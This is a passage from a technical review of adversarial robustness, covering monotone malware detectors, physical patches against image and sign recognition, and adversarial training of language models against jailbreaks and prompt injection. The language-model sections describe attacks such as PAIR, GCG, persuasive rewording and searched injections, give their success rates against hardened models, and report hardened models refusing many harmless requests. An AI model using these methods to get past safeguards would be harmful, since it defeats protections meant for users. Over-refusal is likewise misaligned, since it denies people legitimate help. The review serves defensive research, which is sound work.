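Incer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, on scans from 2011 to 2014 and tested them on programs scanned later. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone classifier caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The researchers call the difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security", but it combines the effects of dropping features and adding the monotone constraint. They didn't attack either classifier, so the security claim depends on the proof and on their judgement of what attackers find easy.

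Adding an ordinary classifier can recover some of the detection lost by using a monotone one. Incer and colleagues tested a pair that flagged a program if either classifier did. The pair caught 73% of malware, compared with 62% for a monotone classifier alone at the same false-positive rate. An attacker limited to the permitted changes could lower the pair's detection rate to 56%, the share that its stricter monotone classifier caught by itself.

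The guarantee covers only malware that the detector recognises, and that share can shrink as malware changes. A monotone classifier trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% in June 2014, when its false-positive rate had risen to 4.6%.

### What the constraint costs

Gimenez and colleagues tested the features and the monotone constraint separately. They chose 40 features of Windows programs whose values are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes many proportions. They then used eight attacks that preserve a program's function to try to disguise 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught.

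| Model | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Neural network, monotone | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |

With EMBER's features, the monotone models were no more robust than the ordinary ones, which is expected when an attacker can lower features by adding content. With the 40 chosen features, even the ordinary models withstood nearly every attack. Almost all the measured robustness therefore came from the features, while the monotone constraint lowered AUC by 16 to 21 points. The constraint adds protection against permitted attacks that nobody has tried, which a test with eight attacks can't measure. Gimenez and colleagues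 don't report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so their AUC loss isn't directly comparable with the 13-point loss found by Incer and colleagues.

If a benign program matches or exceeds a piece of malware on every feature, a monotone detector must score the program at least as high as the malware. Large legitimate programs have many sections and imports, which may explain why the 40 features worked so badly with monotone models. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) describe the same problem for Android in *More Is Never Less*. They report that 32% of malware was matched or exceeded in this way when they used the 10,000 features that detectors commonly use. The share fell to 3% when they used every feature that the extraction software produces.

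Their detector, MalSets, uses all of those features, including names that first appear after training. A language model turns each name into a list of numbers, which a small network converts into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value from any feature in the app, then sums these maxima using non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but can't lower it. Only the final weights have to be non-negative, so the small network can be as flexible as needed.

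The table gives F1 scores on unmodified apps over 30 months. The detectors received 400 new labels a month.

| Detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The monotonicity constraint still lowers MalSets' score by a fifth, but the monotone version does slightly better than an ordinary DeepDrebin. Monotone MalSets scored 35.0 even when limited to the same 10,000 features, so most of its lead over the other monotone detectors comes from its design.

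Herzog and colleagues ran five attacks that insert code from benign apps, up to 100 pieces per app. The strongest, the greedy attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, hid an average of 96.5% of the malware that the ordinary version of MalSets had caught. No attack evaded any monotone detector. This result was guaranteed because all five attacks only add features, and the test used the recorded effects of each piece of code instead of rebuilt apps.

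### Every robust detector is monotone on some features

The accuracy that monotone detectors lose might suggest that a different kind of model could be equally robust at a lower price. Gimenez and colleagues prove that, in a sense, no different kind exists. If no permitted edit can evade a detector f, there are functions g and h such that

f(φ(e)) = (f ∘ h)(g(φ(e)))

where f ∘ h, meaning h followed by f, is monotone. The function g translates the original features into new ones, and f ∘ h is a monotone detector that reads them.

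The idea is easiest to see with labels. Let g produce a single new feature, which is 1 if the robust detector flags the file and 0 if it doesn't. No permitted edit can change the feature from 1 to 0, because that would be a successful evasion. The rule "flag the file if the feature is 1" is monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original detector. (The published proof uses scores. That takes a slightly stronger assumption, because the paper's definition of robustness lets an edit lower the score as long as it stays above the threshold.)

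So monotone models give up nothing in principle if the defender has the right features. The theorem doesn't help find those features, because building g this way requires already having a robust detector.

Gimenez and colleagues try to learn g from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one. The first count falls by 1 and the second rises by 1, but their sum stays the same, so the sum is a safe feature. Their system, ERDALT, looks for such combinations. It learns a matrix L for which

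Lδ ≥ 0

for every feature change δ in its attack examples, and feeds the result to a monotone network. When an attacker chains several edits, the changes add up, and so do the values of Lδ. None of the new features can fall.

The proof assumes that there are only finitely many δ and that the defender has seen all of them. In practice, the same edit often affects two programs differently. Adding a string, for example, shifts the proportions in a small file more than in a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT "empirically robust" and don't claim a guarantee for it.

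On EMBER's features, ERDALT raised a neural network's robustness from 82% to 96% and its AUC from 91.6% to 93.0%. A simpler method, training an ordinary random forest only on the features that no example attack had lowered, reached 100% robustness and an AUC of 95.2%. But the example attacks and the test attacks came from the same software package, and a random forest offers no guarantee against other attacks.

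### Counting changed subtrees in a PDF

A monotone detector's guarantee holds for any number of additions but doesn't cover deletions. Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for PDFs that covered both. They define the distance between two PDFs as the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ. Inserting a thousand pages counts as one change because the pages all belong to the /Pages subtree, even though edits there can switch on up to 1,195 features.

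To check an insertion, the verifier lets every absent feature in one subtree take any value from 0 to 1, holds the rest fixed, and calculates the range of possible scores. If a script adds 3 points and each of two metadata paths subtracts 1, a file with the script and neither path can score from 1 to 3 after an insertion. With a threshold of 0, inserting those paths cannot hide the file. In a neural network, the verifier passes the ranges through layer by layer, which makes them wider than the true ranges. It may therefore fail to verify a file that no such insertion could hide, but every file it does verify is safe from these insertions. During training, Chen and colleagues add the worst loss in the range to the ordinary loss.

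The table gives the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which they could prove that no change of each kind evades the detector.

| Detector | False positives | Deletions in one subtree | Insertions in one subtree | Deletions in two subtrees | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Network with adversarial retraining | 0.15% | 99% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
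| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 8% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Verified training, one subtree | 0.56% | 99.7% | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| Verified training, one subtree and insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99% | 99% | 59% | 89% |

Against the adversarially retrained network, a gradient attack limited to insertions in one subtree failed on 85% of files, but the verifier couldn't prove any file safe. The network's true robustness therefore lies between 0% and 85%. Verified training closed most of the gap between tested and proven robustness, but the network with the broadest guarantee had 27 times the ordinary network's false alarm rate.

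These percentages describe test files, and new malware may not resemble them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore verify properties that hold for every possible input. One is monotonicity, and another lets the detector use features that attackers can change in either direction, as long as changing them never makes it classify as benign an item it had confidently called malicious. In training, a verifier searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the property, the classifier learns to correct the violation, and the process repeats. A detector of Twitter spam accounts that satisfied five such properties caught 5.4% less spam than an ordinary one, with 0.1% more false alarms.

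### Attacks outside the verified class

The PDF guarantees do not cover an attacker who changes many subtrees at once. Chen and colleagues ran an improved version of EvadeML, which has no such limit, against the network verified for one subtree. The attack eventually evaded the network on every file, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network, and needed up to 21 times as many edits as it did against the unverified detectors. The verified network therefore slowed a real attack outside the scope of its guarantees, though an attacker with a few days of computing time could still succeed.

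The improved EvadeML had little success against the monotone trees and the network with the broadest guarantee, partly because it kept deleting the exploit. Chen and colleagues then wrote an attack for each defence. The exploit-moving attack described earlier evaded the monotone trees on every file. The attack on the broadly verified network combined this move with edits scattered over many subtrees. After three weeks, the network still withstood 44% of the attacks. The search had stalled, but the researchers expected a better one to evade the network more often, so 44% isn't a lower limit on its robustness.

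### Removing, rewriting and hiding features

Microsoft has similarly explained on its security blog that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model. How hard that is depends on the attacker's tools. Incer and colleagues treated imports as hard to remove, but acknowledged that a malware author could probably find another route to the same function. On Android, DroidBreaker automates this kind of rewriting. Herzog and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model and describe the removal of malware features as an open problem.

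The proofs also take the feature extractor's output as given. If the extractor misses a script name written in hexadecimal, a feature falls from 1 to 0, which the proof for a monotone detector assumes can't happen. The defender can fix this by decoding names before extracting features, but each such trick needs its own fix.

Chen and colleagues' verification covers 3,416 of their 3,448 malicious test files. The parser they used can handle malformed PDFs, but it couldn't process the other 32, so those files never reached the classifier in a usable form.

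## Image classifiers attacked with physical objects

An attacker who can edit an image file can set each pixel freely, so a feature-space attack on a digital photograph is almost the same as a real one. An attacker who can't edit the file has to put something in front of the camera, such as a sticker on a stop sign or glasses with a printed frame. Hardening an image classifier against small changes to every pixel gives some protection against such objects, but usually much less than against the pixel changes.

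### A little everywhere, or a lot in one place

The limit ε on the change to each pixel is usually small, for example 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A sticker completely changes the small part of the picture it covers and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a sticker covers 5% of the image and changes each pixel there by 128 steps. Averaged over the whole image, the change is 6.4 steps per pixel, which is below the pixel attacker's limit of 8, but every pixel under the sticker exceeds that limit. Raising the limit, ε, to 128 would allow the sticker, but it would also let the attacker turn the entire image a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. So a larger distance limit can't achieve coverage here at any useful accuracy.

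The physical attacker has other difficulties. *AdvScene* (2026) lists what a printed patch has to survive: printing, the camera, sensor noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. Attackers prepare for this with expectation over transformation, a method that looks for one pattern δ that works on average over many simulated views:

max over δ of E over t [ L(θ, A(x, δ, t), y) ]

Here A(x, δ, t) is the photograph x with the pattern δ pasted in after a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change in brightness. L is again the model's loss. Extra penalties keep the pattern smooth and its colours close to those a printer can produce.

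### The adversarial rectangle

In 2020, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, two of whom had worked on the PDF study, tested two pixel-level defences against physical attacks, including eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers on stop signs. Neither defence helped much. One was adversarial training with PGD. The other was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Smoothing is guaranteed to withstand changes below a certain total size, but a sticker makes a far larger change.

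They then replaced the proxy with an attack that alters one small rectangle. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, describe how it searches, first for a position and then for a pattern. Training with it works like this:

1. Try the rectangle at different positions in the image and keep the position that damages the classifier most.
2. Leave the rectangle there and use PGD to choose the pixel values inside it.
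3. Train the classifier on the altered image with its true label.

Finding the rectangle's position first saves time because the attack then optimises only one pattern per image. Classifiers trained on images with these rectangles were highly robust to the physical attacks in the study.

The rectangle used in training is as abstract as the pixel changes it replaced, since nobody prints it and the training doesn't simulate a camera. It differs in changing one small area a lot instead of the whole image a little. Some real attacks don't have that shape either. A glasses frame, for example, runs across the whole face, so the protection against glasses can't come only from training on changes of the same shape. Perhaps the classifier learned not to base its label on any one area of the image.

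Allowing any colours inside a small area accounts for the effects of printing and lighting on a real sticker, because the permitted set already includes whatever pixel values the camera records there. A guarantee for small patches can use the same fact. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser, a method that hides parts of an image behind masks, two at a time. If the classifier gives the right answer for every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final label, because some mask always hides the patch.

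With two ordinarily trained networks, PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images, because the networks misread partly hidden signs. Training them on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The guarantee applies to a patch that takes up 2.4% of the image, so a bigger sticker or several stickers far apart could still succeed. It also does not cover shadows or glare on the rest of the sign. Each image requires 666 passes through the network, which could be too slow for a moving car.

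### Pixel hardening against patches and clothes

Recent studies have often used object detectors, which locate and label objects in a scene, instead of classifiers. A common attack uses a patch or patterned clothes to hide a person from the detector. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran several such attacks on two versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, an ordinary one and one hardened using small changes to all pixels.

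The scores below are average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the people and falls when it reports people who aren't there. A computer added every pattern to the images, and each attacker knew the defence. The last two columns show two attempts to improve on pixel hardening.

| Attack | Ordinary detector | Pixel-hardened | Hardened on pixels and patches (Li and colleagues) | Pixel-hardened, plus a blurring filter (Zhang and colleagues) |
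|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Small changes to all pixels | 12% | 93% | – | 93% |
| Patch on cardboard | 37% | 55% | 78% | 88% |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9% | 10% | – | 62% |
| Clothes with a repeating pattern | 0.2% | 29% | 60% | 70% |
| Camouflage clothes | 0.3% | 40% | 56% | 55% |

Pixel hardening protected almost completely against the attacks it was designed to stop, and it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. It gave partial protection against the cardboard patch and the clothes, but almost none against the T-shirt patch. It may have helped more against the clothes than the T-shirt patch because the clothing attackers had less freedom. One clothing pattern had to repeat across the fabric and the other could use only four camouflage colours, whereas the T-shirt patch could contain anything.

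The result also depends on the detector. On another model, FCOS, Li and colleagues found that pixel hardening lowered the score against the cardboard patch from 54% to 30% but raised the score against repeating patterns from 0% to 30%. On a third, DN-DETR, it raised the patch score from 2% to 24% and had no effect against either kind of clothing. A defender who had tested only Faster R-CNN would have expected at least some benefit in every case.

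The protection that hardening gives a classifier varies with the attacker's target class. Zhang and colleagues attacked a pixel-hardened network with patches covering 10% of the image. The network resisted 76% of attempts to make it classify the image as a throne, but only 16% when the target was a teddy bear.

### Patches alone, and patches with pixel changes

In *PBCAT*, training on patches alone worked worse than training on faint changes to the whole image, contrary to what the results with rectangles suggest. Faster R-CNN trained on square patches scored 35% against the cardboard patch, no better than without hardening, and less than 2% against either kind of clothing. When Li and colleagues added small changes to all pixels during training, the patch score rose to 73% and the clothing scores to 25% and 20%.

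This is consistent with the 2020 result, because the training patches were much weaker than the rectangles. The training patches appeared at random places on each object and changed pixels by at most 64 steps, and their patterns came from gradients that the training computed anyway. Li and colleagues chose this design because a street scene can contain many people and cars, and the earlier method would need a separate search for each one.

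Dividing each patch into 64 tiles and keeping the half the detector was most sensitive to recovered some of the lost precision and produced the scores in the table. Keeping a random half gave only 59% against the cardboard patch and 14% against repeating patterns. Random edits were also a poor substitute for targeted ones in training the raw-byte malware detector.

Making the patches larger didn't prepare the detector for clothes. In a version with 16 tiles, doubling the patch's width cut the score against repeating patterns from 51% to 25%, and the score against the cardboard patch also fell. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch covers so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from. Faint changes over the whole image avoid this problem because they leave the object visible.

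Zhang and colleagues put a filter in front of the pixel-hardened detector and left the detector unchanged. The filter uses a wavelet transform to measure how strongly brightness varies at several scales, then blurs the areas where it varies most, because adversarial patterns tend to show strong variation. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who keeps the variation low enough to avoid the filter can make only small pixel changes, which the detector has already learned to resist.

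Their proof doesn't establish this. It shows that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet values at level i change by at most 2ⁱε. The argument relies on the converse, which is false. Painting a white shirt evenly black changes its pixels as much as possible but creates no variation within the shirt. Some large changes are therefore outside what either the filter or the hardening is designed to handle.

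The combination still did well in tests. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack that used only a narrow range of brightness to evade the filter. It reduced the ordinary detector with the filter to 59%, but the hardened detector with the filter stayed at 93%. Even the most effective of three attacks designed for the combination left it at 88%. The gap in the proof matters mainly because a different attack might find changes that these three missed.

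### Printed patches and filmed clothes

Studies often call an attack physical even when they add the pattern to the image digitally. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) says that "physical" describes its threat model and that it applied all patches digitally. According to Li and colleagues, the 2020 rectangle study also relied on digital tests. Like Zhang and colleagues, they argue that digital tests are harder for a defense to pass than physical ones, because printing, lighting and distance weaken an attack.

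Printing greatly weakens some attacks. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 and another's from 0.98 to 0.77. Printed copies placed in the scene lowered them only to 0.88 and 0.93. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that even its best patches were still sensitive to lighting and the wearer's pose.

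Other printed patches kept their effect. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car. The detector identified the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when they held blank paper, but missed them completely when the paper carried the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports that its patches still worked after being printed and placed in real scenes.

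Digital tests can overestimate a defence even if the attack is weaker when printed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch, taken in different light and from different distances and angles. Most defences that had done well digitally also did well on the photographs, but one, PAD, fell behind several others because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image.

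The best physical result for pixel hardening comes from videos of people wearing adversarial clothes indoors and outdoors. Zhang and colleagues took 192 frames for each of the two kinds of clothing in the table. The ordinary detector scored 0.2% on repeating patterns and 6% on camouflage, while the pixel-hardened detector scored 99% and 100%. The same hardened detector had scored only 29% and 40% on computer-rendered clothes.

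Much of that difference probably comes from what the attacker knew, not from the camera. The filmed clothes were designed against an undefended detector, whereas the rendered patterns targeted the hardened one. Such knowledge also mattered in a digital test, where an ordinary detector with the blurring filter scored 84% against cardboard patches designed without knowledge of the filter, but 59% against patches designed to beat it. Pixel hardening can evidently stop clothes that already exist, but testing it against a determined attacker would require printing and filming new clothes designed for the hardened detector.

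Li and colleagues' physical test has the same weakness. They tested their hardened detector on four videos from the designers of the clothes and report that it found the wearers in most frames.

### Road signs and commercial cars

A car's sign-recognition system adds further steps between the classifier and the outcome. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models with printed attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the attacks using publicly available models and hoped the attacks would also work on the cars.

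Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on models other than the source model. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the gap, because on the models used in the original papers, two of the three reproduced attacks succeeded about as often as reported and the third succeeded more often.

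The low success rate doesn't show that the manufacturers had hardened their classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that these systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker has to fool the classifier at every moment when it might detect the sign. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability p, the chances of hiding a real sign and creating a false one are

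hiding: pⁿ, creating: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and creating a false one about 97%. Successive camera frames aren't independent, so the true gap may be smaller. But when Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from an apparent 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

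Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still fail to affect a full system with tracking, planning and control. A classifier's evasion robustness can therefore overstate a car's vulnerability to hidden signs. It understates the vulnerability to false signs, because the car also stores a single mistaken detection.

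## Language models trained against changes to their internal vectors

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Searching for such wordings during training takes a lot of computing time, so some researchers instead alter the numbers that represent a request inside the model. Models trained this way resist many text attacks not used in their training, but they also refuse more harmless requests. In the newest study, *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried six versions of the method against prompt injection, a related kind of attack, and none protected better than training on fixed text examples.

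### Shifted vectors and real text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. For a request with tokens v₁ to vₙ, the first layer of the model receives the vectors E(v₁), …, E(vₙ). A vector attack replaces them with

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The table has one entry per token. Nearly all shifted vectors fall between the entries, so they don't correspond to any text. Someone with a copy of the model can feed it these vectors directly, but an attacker using a chat service can only send text. The vector attack is therefore a feature-space attack, whereas a jailbreak, which is made of text, is a realizable attack.

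After the lookup, the vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which produces new vectors called activations. Latent adversarial training changes the activations in one or more of these layers.

### How the training works

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a method they call CAT, for continuous adversarial training. It uses a set of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful reply and a refusal ("Sorry, I can't do that"):

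1. Look up the vectors for a harmful request.
2. Calculate which small changes to them would make the harmful reply more likely, and move them that way. Do this ten times, keeping each shift within ε, which is 5% to 30% of a typical token vector's length, depending on the model.
3. Update the model's weights so that the shifted vectors make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
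4. Train on ordinary conversations too, so that the model stays useful. These make up seven of every eight examples.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner and outer parts of the min-max problem described earlier, except that the attacker aims for one particular harmful reply rather than any error. A variant called CAPO drops step 4 and instead discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour.

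Step 2 is quick because a vector can be moved slightly in whatever direction helps. A text search can only swap one word for another, and it has to run the model to test each swap. R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on text that such a search finds and adds to the request. R2D2 took 2,570 passes through the model to compute one example, while CAT took 20. Over all of training, CAT needed about 700 times fewer passes, partly because it trained on fewer and smaller batches.

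### Jailbreaks before and after training

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ran six text attacks on six models, using 100 harmful requests and trying each jailbreak five times. Four of the attacks add a string of text to the request, and the other two reword it or wrap it in a story. To measure usefulness, they had another language model judge each model's answers to ordinary requests against those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks and how often the judge preferred the tested model's answer.

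| Model | Attack success before | After CAT | Answers preferred before | After CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 8% | 77% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 12% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 2% | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 13% | 91% | 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 22% | 6% | 64% | 42% |

Every model became harder to jailbreak, even though the training had used no jailbreaks. But the loss of usefulness makes the gains hard to interpret, because a model that answers everything badly, or refuses everything, doesn't give useful answers to harmful requests either. The two models that kept the most usefulness, Qwen and Llama-2, also remained the easiest to attack.

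Protection against rewording has varied a lot between models and studies. Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. CAT cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 10% on the model Zephyr, but only from 90% to 78% on Mistral, and left it at 40% on Phi-3-Mini. Fu and Wang reduced PAIR's success rate to 12% on a later version of Mistral, the same hardened model whose answers the judge preferred only 16% of the time.

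Refusals of harmless requests rose too. The harmful requests in training were mostly commands, so Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story". Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of them before CAT and 65% after, while the other four models still answered at least 95%. *MixAT* (2025) used a harder test of 250 harmless requests chosen to reveal excessive refusal. Four models answered at least 98% of these before CAT and only 42% to 52% after.

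Common exam-style benchmarks can miss excessive refusal because they present questions without the formatting that a chat service adds. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked Zephyr 5,700 exam questions in chat format, it refused none before CAT and 217 afterwards. The model trained with R2D2 refused 308, so training on real text doesn't by itself prevent excessive refusal.

### Changing the hidden layers

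Casper and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training to defend against hidden triggers and kinds of attack the developer hadn't foreseen. Their simulated attacker tried to push the model from the right answer to any other. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific harmful reply to aim for, as CAT does. Their attacker changed the input vectors and the activations in four layers spread through the model.

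In their experiment on Llama-3-8B, they also trained a copy on the same kind of refusal examples without any attack, which helps separate the effect of the vector changes from the effect of the examples.

| Text attack | Original | Refusal training only | With vector and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 9% | 14% | 3% |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 49% | 14% | 7% |
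| Added string (GCG) | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Many examples plus an added string | 17% | 3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against three of the four attacks. The vector and latent changes cut the remaining attack success roughly in half in one case and by more than half in the others. They lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam by about 2.5 points, and it still complied with nearly all of the researchers' harmless requests.

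These success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. In manual tests, they also found that an innocent pretext could still get a harmful answer from the hardened model. When *MixAT* tested the released model with a wider set of attacks, at least one of them worked on 40% of harmful requests. For a model retrained with the public code, the figure was 67.5%.

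### Mixing vector changes with real text

*MixAT* combines the two kinds of training example. It first rewords a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then shifts the vectors of the reworded text. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, training draws on vectors of the form

x′ + δ, where x′ is in R(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

About half the batches use these examples, and the rest shift the vectors of the original requests. The study also trained comparison models on vector changes alone, on rewordings alone, and on both without combining them in a single example. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. In the fourth column of figures, a harmful request counts as answered if the model gave a harmful reply when asked directly or under any of six attacks.

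| Training | Persuasive rewording | Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Added string (GCG) | At least one works | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 98% |
| Vectors only (CAT) | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 84% |
| Side by side | 10% | 25% | 20% | 37.5% | 33% |
| Combined | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 40% |
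| Combined, with some added strings | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 48% |

Vector training mainly stopped added strings, while training on rewordings mainly stopped other rewordings. Each left the model open to the attacks the other stopped, so an attacker who tried every method still succeeded on most requests. Combining the two worked far better than either alone, and better than using them side by side. On the three other models, an attacker who tried every method succeeded on 7.5% to 15% of requests after combined training, compared with 67.5% to 92.5% after vector training and 77.5% to 100% after training on rewordings.

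More frequent refusals can't explain the whole gain, because the models trained on vectors alone refused about as many harmless requests as those given combined training but remained much easier to jailbreak. Small differences in the table mean little, since each test used only 40 harmful requests and a single request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

Combined training took about four hours on two graphics processors for Zephyr, less than the study's CAT run, which ran for more steps. Including the added strings in training took about eight times as much compute. The rewordings also had to be updated as the model changed during training. When the study instead prepared all the training attacks in advance, using the original Llama-3, the success rate for an attacker who could use every method rose from 25% to 52.5%.

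### Prompt injection and stronger attackers

In prompt injection, the user is honest, but a document or web page that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues wanted to harden models against this without much computation, and they tried vector training first. They inserted ten extra vectors, initially those of common words, into each injected instruction and adjusted them to make the model obey it. They tried three places to insert the vectors and either five or ten adjustment steps, making six versions in all.

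On a test with fixed injections, these models obeyed the injections 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed text. Ten steps gave better protection than five, but the models became less useful. One version's score on a difficult knowledge exam fell from about 47% to 26%.

However, fixed injections are a poor test of how well a model resists a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues also trained models on injections that another language model had improved by trial and error, with up to 240 attempts for each training example. They tested these models against three attackers not used in training. Two made up to 800 attempts to find a working injection, and the third, a language model trained to write injections, made up to ten. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B followed the injections.

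| Training | Fixed injections | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Extra vectors, lowest of six | 2.2% | – | – | – |
| Searched text | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched text, new training objective | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

With the original training objective, models trained on searched text did slightly worse than models trained on fixed text against the fixed injections, but far better against every attacker that adapted. The vector-trained models might have done the same, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attacks on them. Their result shows that this kind of vector training gives no advantage on an easy test and can have significant drawbacks, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against a strong attacker. The extra vectors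 also differ from the small shifts used in CAT.

The training objective may also have limited the vector-trained models. All six vector versions used the older objective, which discourages the model from moving too far from the original, as measured on inputs that contain the injection. Because the original model obeys injections, this objective partly rewards staying vulnerable. The new objective compares the hardened model's behaviour on an injected input with the original's behaviour on the same input without the injection. CAPO also leaves the attack out of the original model's input, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that including it made training unstable.

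Searching for real text still takes a lot of computation. Training the Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, whereas Fu and Wang's vector training of a similar model took about 15 minutes, though for a different task. But the defender can reuse the text the search finds. Chen and colleagues saved the injections and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which then obeyed the same three attackers at most 13.3% of the time. Training on the prepared attacks in *MixAT* was much less effective, perhaps because those attacks all targeted an unhardened model, while Chen and colleagues had searched again as their model improved.

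### Why protection extends beyond the training set

The coverage argument can't explain any of this transfer. CAT's attack can shift each existing vector a short distance but never adds one, so a 20-token request always has 20 vectors. A jailbreak may add 20 more tokens or replace every word, which puts its vectors outside the set used in training. That set probably doesn't include many single-word substitutions either, since they usually require larger shifts.

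To test whether the vector attack mattered, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini without it. The success rate of added strings changed by only 2.5 points, whereas with the attack it had fallen by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-Mini. Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training alone helped considerably, but they used different data and a different objective. How much the shifted vectors help evidently depends on the rest of the training.

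One explanation is that vector attacks and text attacks exploit the same weakness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained versions of Gemma with different settings and found that the versions more resistant to vector attacks were also more resistant to added strings, with a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. Because these were all versions of one model, a general tendency to refuse could have produced the same pattern.

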